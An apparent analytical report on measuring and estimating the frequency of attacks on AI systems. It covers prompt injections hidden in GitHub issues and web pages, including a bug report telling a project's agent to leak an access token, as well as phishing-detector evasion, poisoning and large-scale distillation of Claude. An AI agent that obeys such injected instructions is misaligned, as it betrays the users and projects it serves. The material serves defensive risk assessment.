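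Hidden messages to AI systems rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new items in four months, but the largest and fastest-growing category, up fivefold, was projects leaving notes for their own agents. A defender who tracks only the overall rate of hidden instructions therefore cannot tell whether attacks have become more common.

The attacks were also unevenly spread. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects belonging to six well-known technology companies, and 24 addressed a particular agent that the project runs. In July 2026, for example, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project, with hidden text instructing the project's agent to copy an access token to a place from which it could leak. Nine attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers must have read the project's configuration. The rate of one in 3.3 million is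 therefore too high for an obscure project and much too low for a famous one that uses agents openly.

### Looking for evasion among phishing pages

There is no public archive of everything that companies' detectors have classified, so outsiders can't count evasion attacks in the same way. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues got around this by working with a security company whose machine-learning system identifies phishing pages from their appearance. They wanted to know whether real attackers use the methods common in research papers, in which software calculates how each small change to an image would affect the model's output (the gradient) and then makes the most damaging changes.

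In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. For the 40 most commonly imitated domains, it flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers searched these for possible deliberate attempts to confuse the model and stopped at 100 examples, after about 4,600 pages. Most of the rest were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

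The 100 phishing pages relied on simple tricks, often several at once. Attackers changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped it or other elements in 20. Some left out the name or the logo. Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign of gradient-based methods but don't claim to have ruled them out, because only the attacker knows for certain how a page was made.

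If the second half of the pile resembled the first, the whole pile contained about 200 such pages, or at most roughly one in a thousand of all the pages analysed. But the study examined only pages that the model had classified with low confidence. A successful evasion attack makes the model misclassify a page with high confidence, so that page would never have reached the analysts. The study is therefore strong evidence that simple tricks were common among the low-confidence pages, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks were rare.

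### Surveys and incident databases

Practitioners might know about attacks that no scan can detect. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four, or 17.3%, said yes, but only five, or 3.6% of all respondents, described what the researchers judged to be attacks on machine learning. The other descriptions were of data breaches or ordinary security problems such as botnets, or were too vague to classify.

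Three of the five described evasion and two described poisoning. In one of the poisoning cases, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. That leaves three fairly plausible attacks among 139 people.

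The question covered any time in the past, so 17.3% and 3.6% are not yearly rates. The sample also wasn't random. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined to take part, some because they had never encountered the subject. Their absence would make attacks look more common than they are, but unnoticed attacks would have the opposite effect, which could be much larger for poisoning and model extraction.

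Incident databases collect reports from the press and the public. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then had over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The search term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These numbers are low partly because a journalist who writes about someone fooling a spam filter is unlikely to use either term.

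Far more data is available in 2026, but it still doesn't establish how often attacks happen. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents for the August 2026 edition from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes determined about 75% of the ranking and the incidents about 25%.

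Prompt injection came first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop prompt injection, so that fewer clear cases reach a public database. That could well be true, but the database would look much the same if few people were attempting the attack, or if many were succeeding without the victims noticing. The incident data can't show which explanation is right, and the votes are just as uncertain because the voters have no better counts.

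The total isn't much use as a numerator either, because it can include things that weren't attacks. A vulnerability database may list a flaw that a researcher found and nobody ever attacked, and a collection of AI harms includes accidents.

### From a page to a loss

For an injection on a web page to cause a loss, an agent has to read the page, the instruction has to reach the model, and the model has to act on it in a way that does damage. The web scans measure only whether the injected text is on the page.

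Suppose a company has 1,000 employees whose assistants each read 50 web pages per working day, or 12.5 million pages a year. At 8 per million, about 100 of those pages would contain an injection. That is probably too many, because Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular websites, which employees are more likely to visit. Also, about half of the injections in the combined dataset were in HTTP headers, which don't reach an assistant that receives only the page's text, so about 50 remain. If the assistants followed 3.9% of these, the rate for plain text in the trials, the company would have about two successful injections a year, and the most likely result of each would be some nonsense in a summary.

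If 13 in 15,387 injections aim at data theft, the company's assistants would encounter such an attempt, successful or not, only about once in 12 years. This estimate multiplies averages from different samples and assumes that nobody targets the company specifically, so it could be wrong by a large factor. None of these studies measures how often working agents encounter an injection, which would require logs from the agents themselves or from decoys.

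Attacks reach agents more easily on GitHub. If a project runs an agent to sort issues, an attack in an issue will normally reach it, because the agent is supposed to read every new one. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models in an offline test. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no model complied once the researchers had stripped the hidden comments from the text. The test gives a rare and useful measure of how often real attacks succeed once a model has read them, but it doesn't show what happened when the attackers first posted them.

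These counts help the firm with the email assistant less than they help a company whose agents browse the web or read GitHub issues, because none of them covers private email. An attacker who uses email also chooses the recipient instead of waiting for an agent to find a page, so the number of attempts depends on how many attackers decide to target this firm. The prevalence of injections on public pages gives almost no indication of that number, so the security team's estimate still ranges from one to a thousand attempts a year.

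## What can be inferred when no attack has been seen

The firm with the email assistant also has its own incident log, which is empty. An empty log can set an upper limit on the attempt rate. The limit is lower the longer the firm has been watching and the larger the share of attacks it would have noticed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a company has run 200 assistants for ten months, or 2,000 assistant-months, without seeing an attack. Let p be the chance that someone attacks a given assistant in a given month. If the months are independent, the chance of no attack in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which an empty record would be a surprise, which statisticians conventionally put at a 5% chance:

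(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it, when n is above 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

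For 2,000 assistant-months, the upper limit is 0.15% a month, which still allows up to 3.6 attacks a year across all 200 assistants. This limit is not an estimate of the rate. If the true rate were 0.1% a month, a record this long would contain no attacks about one time in seven, and if the true rate were zero, it would never contain any.

The calculation assumes that the observations are independent. If attackers tend to send the same message to all 200 assistants at once, the company has only ten independent observations, one for each month, instead of 2,000. Solving the equation for n = 10 gives a limit of 26% a month.

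### Correcting for attacks that nobody notices

The calculation so far assumes that the company would have noticed every attack. If it notices only a share d of them, the rule limits the rate of noticed attacks, d × p, and the limit on p becomes

p ≈ 3/(d × n)

If the company would notice one attack in ten, the limit rises from 0.15% to 1.5% a month, the same as for 200 assistant-months of perfect monitoring. If it would notice only one in a hundred, the limit is 15%. If d might be zero, as it might be for backdoors at many companies, seeing no attacks sets no limit.

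A company can estimate d by planting harmless test injections and counting how many its staff or software report. But if it plants 20 and they report two, the 95% interval for d is about 1% to 32%, and at the bottom of that interval the upper limit on p is about 12% a month. Using the worst plausible value at each step overstates the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the same problem about the rule of three in general. But the tests include only attacks the testers thought of, so d may be lower for real ones.

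For the firm with the email assistant, the decision could depend on d, the share of attempts it would notice. If it has two years of logs with no recorded attempt and would notice one attempt in ten, the upper limit is 3/(0.1 × 2), or 15 attempts a year. That is below the break-even rate of 30, so the firm could turn down the $30,000 defence. If it would notice only one in a hundred, the limit is 150 and the logs don't settle the decision. The firm would need to notice more than one attempt in 20 to bring the limit below the break-even rate. A firm that notices only successful attacks can't do this at a 2% success rate, because it would notice at most 2% of attempts.

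### How much depends on the starting assumption

The rule of three uses only the record. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes about the rate before seeing the record, and then updates it with the record. When events occur at random at a steady rate (a Poisson process), a gamma distribution is a convenient prior because the updated distribution is also a gamma, as *On Bayesian analysis of on-off measurements* (2016) shows for counting experiments in physics.

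A gamma prior has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/b. It is roughly equivalent to having already seen a attacks in b assistant-months. After T more assistant-months with no attack noticed, a stays the same and b becomes b + d × T, so the new mean is

a/(b + d × T)

The table shows the results of applying three priors to the same 2,000 assistant-months, in which no attack was seen. Given this data, the analyst is 95% sure that the true monthly rate is no higher than the "95% point".

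| Prior | Mean before the data | Mean and 95% point, every attack noticed | Mean and 95% point, one in ten noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (a = 1, b = 0) | undefined | 0.05%, 0.15% | 0.5%, 1.5% |
| Low rate (a = 0.5, b = 5,000) | 0.01% | 0.007%, 0.027% | 0.010%, 0.037% |
| High rate (a = 2, b = 100) | 2% | 0.095%, 0.23% | 0.67%, 1.6% |

The flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, reproduces the rule of three. The other two analysts' estimates start 200-fold apart. The data narrow that gap to about 13-fold if every attack is detected, but only to 69-fold if one in ten is.

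The flat and high-rate priors end with similar 95% points. This fits a result that *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* (D'Agostini, 2003) reports from earlier work on gravitational-wave searches: the upper limit hardly depends on the exact prior, as long as the prior treats rates the detector could pick up as plausible. The low-rate prior doesn't, so its limit mostly reflects the analyst's assumptions. D'Agostini concludes that "objective" probability limits make no sense here, and prefers to report the detector's sensitivity. The email firm would then report that it would probably have noticed something if there had been more than 15 attempts a year.

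When there are no events, the priors statisticians commonly use to represent ignorance give very different answers, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. They recommend using real prior knowledge instead, and rework an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that figure lowers the 95% point to 0.11%.

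That result probably depends too much on the shape of the prior. The prior's mean is 0.15%, but about two-thirds of its weight lies on rates below one in a million. Few doctors would believe a rate that low for a drug whose predecessor harmed one patient in 670. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) reports that intervals from a prior of this kind contained the true value only about 10% of the time, even when the prior was centred on exactly that value. Analysts should therefore check both a prior's mean and where its weight lies.

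Winkler and colleagues argue against using the upper limit as the estimate. In their example, a newborn was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three limit for the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the average of their updated distribution. The upper limit was cautious about the test, but it made the disorder look less likely. A security team that used the upper limit for a detector with no false alarms so far would likewise underestimate the chance that its first alert was real. If a team ranks attacks using the upper limit for those it has never seen and the average for those it has counted, the unseen ones will tend to come out on top. Calculating expected loss requires the average for both.

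### Choosing a reference class

A prior usually comes from a reference class, a set of better-measured cases whose rate stands in for the missing one. Suppose the email firm receives 500,000 messages a year from outside. Nakibly and Babo's census of GitHub found one hidden attack in 3.3 million items. At that rate, the firm would face one attempt every six or seven years. The web scan by Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 8 pages per million, which would mean four attempts a year, most of them harmless. If one message in 1,000 is a phishing email, and every phisher also adds instructions for AI systems, the firm would face 500 attempts a year. The first two estimates are well below the firm's break-even rate of 30 attempts a year, and the third is far above it.

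Attacks on GitHub and the web use the same technique as the attack on the firm. Phishing arrives by the same route and gives attackers the same freedom to choose a victim. Those similarities probably matter more for the attempt rate, which depends on what attackers stand to gain and what they have to spend. But nobody knows what share of phishers would bother with hidden instructions, so 500 attempts a year is better treated as a ceiling. The defence pays for itself if that share is above 6%. The firm can check this in the phishing emails its filter has already caught. If 1,000 of them contain no hidden instructions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%, or about 1.5 attempts a year. The check would miss injections in emails that don't look like phishing, because the filter would have let them through.

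The estimate depends as much on the period chosen as on the type of attack. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, covers worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. Since 2009, two worms that damage data, WannaCry and NotPetya, have each caused at least $1 billion in losses, both in 2017. If the rate has been constant, the chance of such a worm is about 13% a year. But from 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. An analyst who expects AI to give individuals that ability again might consider the earlier period a better guide, although most worms then did a different kind of damage.

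### Asking experts

Where no reference class fits well, an analyst can use structured expert elicitation, a family of procedures for turning experts' judgements into numbers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, trace it to the Delphi method of the 1960s, in which experts answer separately, see one another's anonymised answers and then answer again. A recent version, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), asks each expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), these four questions reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their reasons, mainly to clear up misunderstandings, and revise their answers alone.

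An expert is well calibrated if, for example, the true value falls inside their 90% ranges about 90% of the time. Analysts can test this with questions whose answers they already know, then give more weight to the experts who do well.

How the firm combines the experts' answers can change its decision. If three experts expect 1, 10 and 1,000 attempts a year on the email assistant, the median is 10 and the average is 337. The firm should buy the defence at 337 attempts a year but not at 10. If each expert is equally likely to be right, expected loss depends on the average, which comes almost entirely from the third expert's estimate.

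Researchers have applied these methods to criminals' use of AI, which is a different subject from attacks on AI systems but has the same shortage of data. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues ran a two-hour pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). They told experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of successfully creating malware without AI, showed them five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty, and asked how the chance would change if an AI model could solve each one. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the team excluded two who had misread the question.

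The experts worked in two groups. On the fourth puzzle, one group's first answers ranged from 40% to 60%, and discussion narrowed them to 55% to 60%. In the other group, answers of 32% and 35% both became 33%. The first group thought that such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the second thought that isolated puzzles had little to do with the messy work of building malware. Someone who ran only one group would have seen close agreement and probably trusted it too much.

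Later that year, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked about attempt rates as well in a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Over two rounds, with a discussion led by experienced forecasters in between, the experts estimated how AI would change the parts of one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Their answers varied much more for quantities (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, damage per attack) than for probabilities of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Elicitation was therefore least precise for attempt rates, which defenders most need to know.

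The team also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Experts simulated by a language model came close to the human panel on probabilities but gave figures up to 70% lower on quantities, so they cannot yet replace human experts for estimating attempt rates. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

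Better panels are hard to assemble because of the cost of elicitation and the shortage of people who know both AI and the relevant field, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report. Broader questions attract more participants. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But a firm can't convert an answer like that into attempts per year, and a large panel doesn't correct errors its members share. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, specialists did about as well as superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025.

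### When attackers and systems change

The main objection to all these methods is that they assume the future will resemble the sample. Attackers adapt, and companies keep changing what their assistants can do. A reader commenting on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether attacks might rise sharply once one proves very profitable, then fall as victims improve their defences. An average over quiet years would miss both changes.

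The history of worms shows how abruptly such a change can happen. From 2009 to 2016 no data-damaging worm caused a billion dollars in losses, so the rule of three would have put the rate at no more than about one every 2.7 years. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. As Halstead and Righetti recount, both WannaCry and NotPetya used them within about two months. The estimate from the previous eight years was based on attackers who mostly lacked such tools.

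Analysts can give old data less weight than new, by using short windows or discounting older months, and they can widen their intervals. Suppose the email firm halves the weight of its evidence every six months. Its two years of logs then count as about eight months, and with one attempt in ten noticed, the limit rises from 15 attempts a year to 44. That is above the break-even rate, so the log no longer justifies turning down the defence. Waiting wouldn't help much, because with this discount even an endless empty log counts as less than nine months, and the limit never falls below about 42. To lower it further, the firm would have to notice a larger share of attempts.

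This works well for gradual change but less well for sudden change, because no weighting of past months can reveal a tool that attackers don't have yet. Experts can try to look ahead, but their forecasts can also become outdated. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build the kind of exploit behind those two worms. The median expert answered 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. After Anthropic developed its Claude Mythos model, the report described both forecasts as conservative.

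Separate estimates for different futures are more useful than one very wide interval. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. A firm could similarly estimate its attempt rate under present conditions and, separately, for the year after criminals find a way to profit from the attack.

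It should also restart its count whenever it replaces the model or gives the assistant access to something worth stealing, unless it has reason to think attackers won't respond to the change. If it notices one attempt in ten, an empty log one month after a restart only limits the rate to at most 360 attempts a year.

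## Why attackers leave known attacks unused, and when they start

An attempt rate results from many people's choices about how to spend their time and money. Someone who wants a firm's customer records can phish its staff, buy a stolen password, break in through an unpatched server or hide instructions in an email to its AI assistant. Hidden instructions could work well and still go unused for years because one of the other methods pays better.

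### Expected profit and the next-best attack

Around 2010, most internet users ignored most security advice and came to little harm. In one survey, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share of users who lost control of an account each year below 5%. Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain the gap in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* Criminals who attack in bulk spend money on failed attempts as well as successful ones, so a few easy victims don't make an attack worthwhile unless it is profitable on average.

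In slightly simplified notation, Florêncio and Herley write the profit from attacking N people as

expected profit = (1 − f) × (s₁G₁ + s₂G₂ + … + s_N G_N) − C

Here s is the chance that a given person falls for the attack, G is what the attacker gains from that person, f is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, and C is the cost of the whole campaign. A laboratory success rate estimates only s.

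Their best-known example is the person who uses a dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens about one account in a million. If that account holds $100 and 100 criminals try the same attack, they all get into the same account, and each can expect about $1 for every million people attacked.

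A profitable attack can go unused if attackers know a more profitable one. Researchers found a way to use a stolen European payment card without its PIN. But European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked PIN protection, so thieves had little reason to use the new attack.

Attackers can start using a known attack suddenly, as an invented example shows. A criminal can run one of two email campaigns, each costing $5,000 and reaching a million inboxes. Ordinary phishing brings in $20,000. The other campaign uses hidden instructions, which work only where an AI assistant reads the mail, as it does in 1% of inboxes. In those inboxes the instructions succeed 2% of the time, and one success in ten produces data that sells for $500, so the campaign brings in $10,000. The criminal chooses phishing because its profit is $15,000 rather than $5,000. Once assistants read the mail in more than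 2% of inboxes, hidden instructions become more profitable and the criminal switches. Attempts go from zero to a million emails per campaign, although the success rate is still 2%.

Real changes are usually more gradual, because attackers with different skills and costs switch at different times. A criminal might also put both attacks in one email, and then hidden instructions are worth adding as long as they bring in more money than they cost to add.

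The model covers only people who attack strangers for money. Florêncio and Herley exclude attacks motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as advanced persistent threats, which are long, well-resourced intrusions into a chosen target. Many of the instructions researchers have found on web pages are pranks or attempts to keep scrapers away, so the model is little help in estimating how common those are.

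### Costs that laboratory tests leave out

In July 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained on Twitter why altered inputs that fool a model were not his company's main concern. Apruzzese and colleagues quote his argument that computing an altered input takes much less effort than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common feature for defenders to recognise. Berlin also asked why Sophos should prioritise this attack when many more common ones already got past detection. This is one executive's opinion, but Sophos sees a lot of malware, and criminals with working methods would have had little reason to develop a new one.

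The defences around a model also make attacks harder. Apruzzese and colleagues, including a co-author at Meta, describe Facebook's system for stopping spam, which has four layers. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, which blocks the rapid repeated queries that many published attacks need. The access layer checks whether an account obtained its right to post legitimately. The activity layer looks for behaviour unlike that of normal users, such as acting too fast. Only the application layer examines the content itself, and it contains most of the deep-learning models that researchers usually attack. Blocked spammers typically can't tell which layer stopped them. If each of the other three layers independently let through one spam post in five, an attack that beat the content model 90% of the time would succeed about 0.7% of the time overall.

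Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by counting queries to the model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they used. The winners, two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky, used 320, while the third-placed entrant used 608 and the fourth-placed team used 9,982.

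The winning attack used the fewest queries, but it arrived on the last of the contest's 42 days and relied on extensive expertise in web pages. The third-placed entrant, working alone, finished on day 12, and the fourth-placed team seems to have automated most of its work. The 42 days overstate the winners' labour, since they held back to see how their rivals did, but Apruzzese and colleagues are right that the query count leaves out most of the effort. The winners had planned a method that needed many queries, but dropped it when they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred. A criminal has no ranking to worry about and would probably prefer the automated approach wherever a detector allows thousands of queries. Limiting queries can therefore deter attackers even when it doesn't make the attack impossible, because it forces them to spend expert time instead.

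### Finding a target worth the effort

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) divides for-profit attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. In a scalable attack, such as mass phishing, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. In a non-scalable attack, each target takes some work, so the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. Attackers using non-scalable attacks therefore need a cheap way to tell which targets will be profitable.

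Suppose a fraction d of all targets would be profitable, and the attacker needs at least a fraction T of attacks to pay off. The attacker selects targets by some visible sign, which picks out a share tp of the profitable targets and a share fp of the others. When d is small, the fraction of attacks that pay off is about d × tp/fp, so the attacker needs

tp/fp ≥ T/d

If one target in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 has to pay off, the sign an attacker uses to pick targets must be about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Herley cites figures for mammograms that give a ratio of about 14.5, after decades of medical research. An attacker who can't find a sign that good will leave most of the profitable targets alone.

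Such a sign is easy to find on GitHub, because attackers can read the published configuration of a project's AI agent, as some evidently did. The firm with the email assistant is harder to pick out, because outsiders can't see what its assistant reads or has access to. Advertising the assistant and its access to customer records would make the firm easier to find. Herley also suggests creating decoys that look profitable, such as fake bank accounts, because every attack on one wastes the attacker's effort.

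Attackers also have difficulty turning access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves who steal passwords need money mules, people who receive the money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Thieves can use each mule only once or twice, and Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. Someone who hijacks an AI assistant faces a similar problem unless the assistant can reach something that is easy to sell.

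### When attackers react to defences

If attackers choose the most profitable attack, a defence that makes one attack less profitable will change the rates of others. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, and Gerald Brown, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, raised this problem in a dispute about terrorism. The US Department of Homeland Security had been calculating risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the consequences. This is the expected-loss product under other names. The method came from engineering, where parts such as pumps don't change how they fail in response to a risk assessment.

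An attacker may read the defender's ranking of likely attacks, or at least observe which defences it led to. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical attacker who avoids whatever the defender ranks as most likely, expecting it to be well guarded, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker, unsure what would work, might choose the attack at the top of the list, so that any ranking would turn out to be correct.

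Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers may also know things the defender doesn't. In another example, the defender has records of two types of attack but can't tell which attackers were highly trained.

| Attackers | Attack A: successes | Attack B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly trained | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

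The defender sees only the bottom row and strengthens the defences against A. Attackers of both kinds then move to B and succeed about twice as often as they did with A. A's overall success rate looked high only because the best attackers had been using it. Success rates from the field could mislead a defender of AI systems in the same way if skilled attackers currently prefer one technique.

Brown and Cox also illustrate the value of hedging with a numerical example. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, they will try A instead the 40% of the time that B would fail. Defending only against B therefore saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting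 the defence saves 576,000.

*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) quotes a reply from Ezell and Collins, two of the analysts whose work Brown and Cox had criticised. Ezell and Collins argued that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating probabilities, and that nobody had shown the alternative would work beyond toy examples. They also pointed to a government crisis-warning project with a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox responded that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They also quoted an evaluation of the warning project, which found that a crude model could come close to the target mainly by predicting that whatever was happening would continue. Such a model misses every new outbreak of conflict, and a defender who assumes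 that an unused attack will stay unused will likewise fail to predict its first use.

The counterexamples show that a fixed attack probability can lead to a bad decision, but not that probabilities are useless. The 576,000 figure is itself an expected value, calculated after working out how the attacker would respond. The advice to hedge against every plausible probability also has limits. If the email firm prepared for the worst case of 1,000 attempts a year, it would buy the defence and, by the same reasoning, nearly every other defence on offer.

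A more practical step is to include the attacker's likely response in the calculation. The firm's break-even rate was 30 attempts a year, at an average loss of $1,000 each, if attackers who met the defence gave up. If half of them phished the staff instead, at the same average loss per attempt, the defence would save only $500 per attempt and the break-even rate would rise to 60.

### A forecast that was too high

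Apruzzese and colleagues quote a 2020 prediction by the research firm Gartner that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use training-data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). Nobody counts cyberattacks by those categories, but the available evidence suggests a far lower figure. In a 2022 survey of 139 practitioners, only five described anything from their whole careers that the researchers accepted as an attack on machine learning. Many attacks go unnoticed, but a security company such as Sophos is unlikely to have overlooked nearly a third of cyberattacks.

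Whether Gartner's forecast was wrong depends on definitions, though. The share would be much higher if every phishing page with a blurred logo counted as an adversarial example. If Gartner meant 30% of attacks on AI systems rather than 30% of all cyberattacks, the claim was much narrower and could have been right. On the broader reading, the forecast could come true only if criminals abandoned methods that still worked, and they had no reason to do that by 2022.

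### A judgement that was too low

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gets much of the economics right but makes the opposite mistake about one attack. It argues that most companies shouldn't pay to make their models resistant to attack, partly because attackers usually have easier options. For example, someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis could alter the medical record instead of subtly changing the scan. The paper rates each kind of attack by how much the attacker knows about the model. In the table, p is the share of all the model's predictions that are attacks.

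| Attack | Attacker can only query the model | Attacker knows some details | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic (p near 0) | Unrealistic (p near 0) | Impractical (p near 0) |
| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable (p low) | Solvable (p low) | Impractical (p near 0) |
| Evasion | Realistic (p low) | Realistic (p medium) | Impractical (p near 0) |

"Solvable" means that the attack could happen but existing techniques can largely prevent it. "Impractical" means that getting the necessary information would take too many resources. The ratings come from the researchers' judgement, not from counts. The poisoning row rests partly on the argument that an attacker who must alter a lot of data would do better to put the effort elsewhere. The 2025 finding that 250 documents can be enough weakens that argument for language models, although nobody has shown that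 poisoning has become more common.

Raff and colleagues call model theft "problematically unrealistic" in their text, a stronger judgement than the one in their table. They ask why a thief wouldn't simply build a model, since a stolen copy can never be better than the original. They note that volunteers reproduced much of the ability of OpenAI's GPT within about a year and released the result for free. Copying a translation service with over 100 languages would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times, once for each pair of languages.

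In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting the abilities of its Claude models on a large scale (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total, averaging about 670 exchanges each, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other firms.

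This account comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accuses and used the announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records. The number of attempted attacks could be 16 million, 24,000 or three, depending on the unit counted. Three, the number of campaigns, is probably the most useful figure for another developer estimating its own risk.

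Distillation belongs to the same family of attack that Raff and colleagues had in mind, but they were thinking of someone who wants a copy of the whole model. According to Anthropic, the three companies already had their own models and wanted particular skills, mainly coding, reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to provide a training signal for its own model. A company that takes only the skills it lacks won't necessarily stay behind the original in everything, and it doesn't have to repeat the attack for every ability the original has.

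Raff and colleagues were right to ask whether stealing a model is clearly cheaper than building one. If Anthropic's account is correct, though, they misjudged the answer for companies racing to match the best language models. Their table is easier to defend. In the version published in 2025, they add that the ratings describe an average company and that an attack rated impractical might be a realistic concern for a particular one. Anthropic is far from average, and three campaigns against it are weak evidence about the risk to a firm whose model predicts late deliveries. Even for Anthropic, p could be low, because 16 million exchanges may be a small share of its traffic.

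Their advice on defences had mixed results. They recommended differential privacy, which adds randomness so that a model's answers reveal little about any one training record, but a company that wants coding skills doesn't need individual records. They also suggested requiring customers to register with a credit card or a key, which is of limited use against someone who can obtain 24,000 accounts. A better suggestion was to look for customers whose queries don't fit their supposed purpose. Anthropic describes recognising the campaigns in much the same way, from huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few skills.

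### What changes the rate

The value of the target seems to matter most. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. GitHub attacks also cluster around well-known technology companies, which fits the same pattern. So a firm can expect more attempts when it connects an assistant to something valuable and outsiders can tell.

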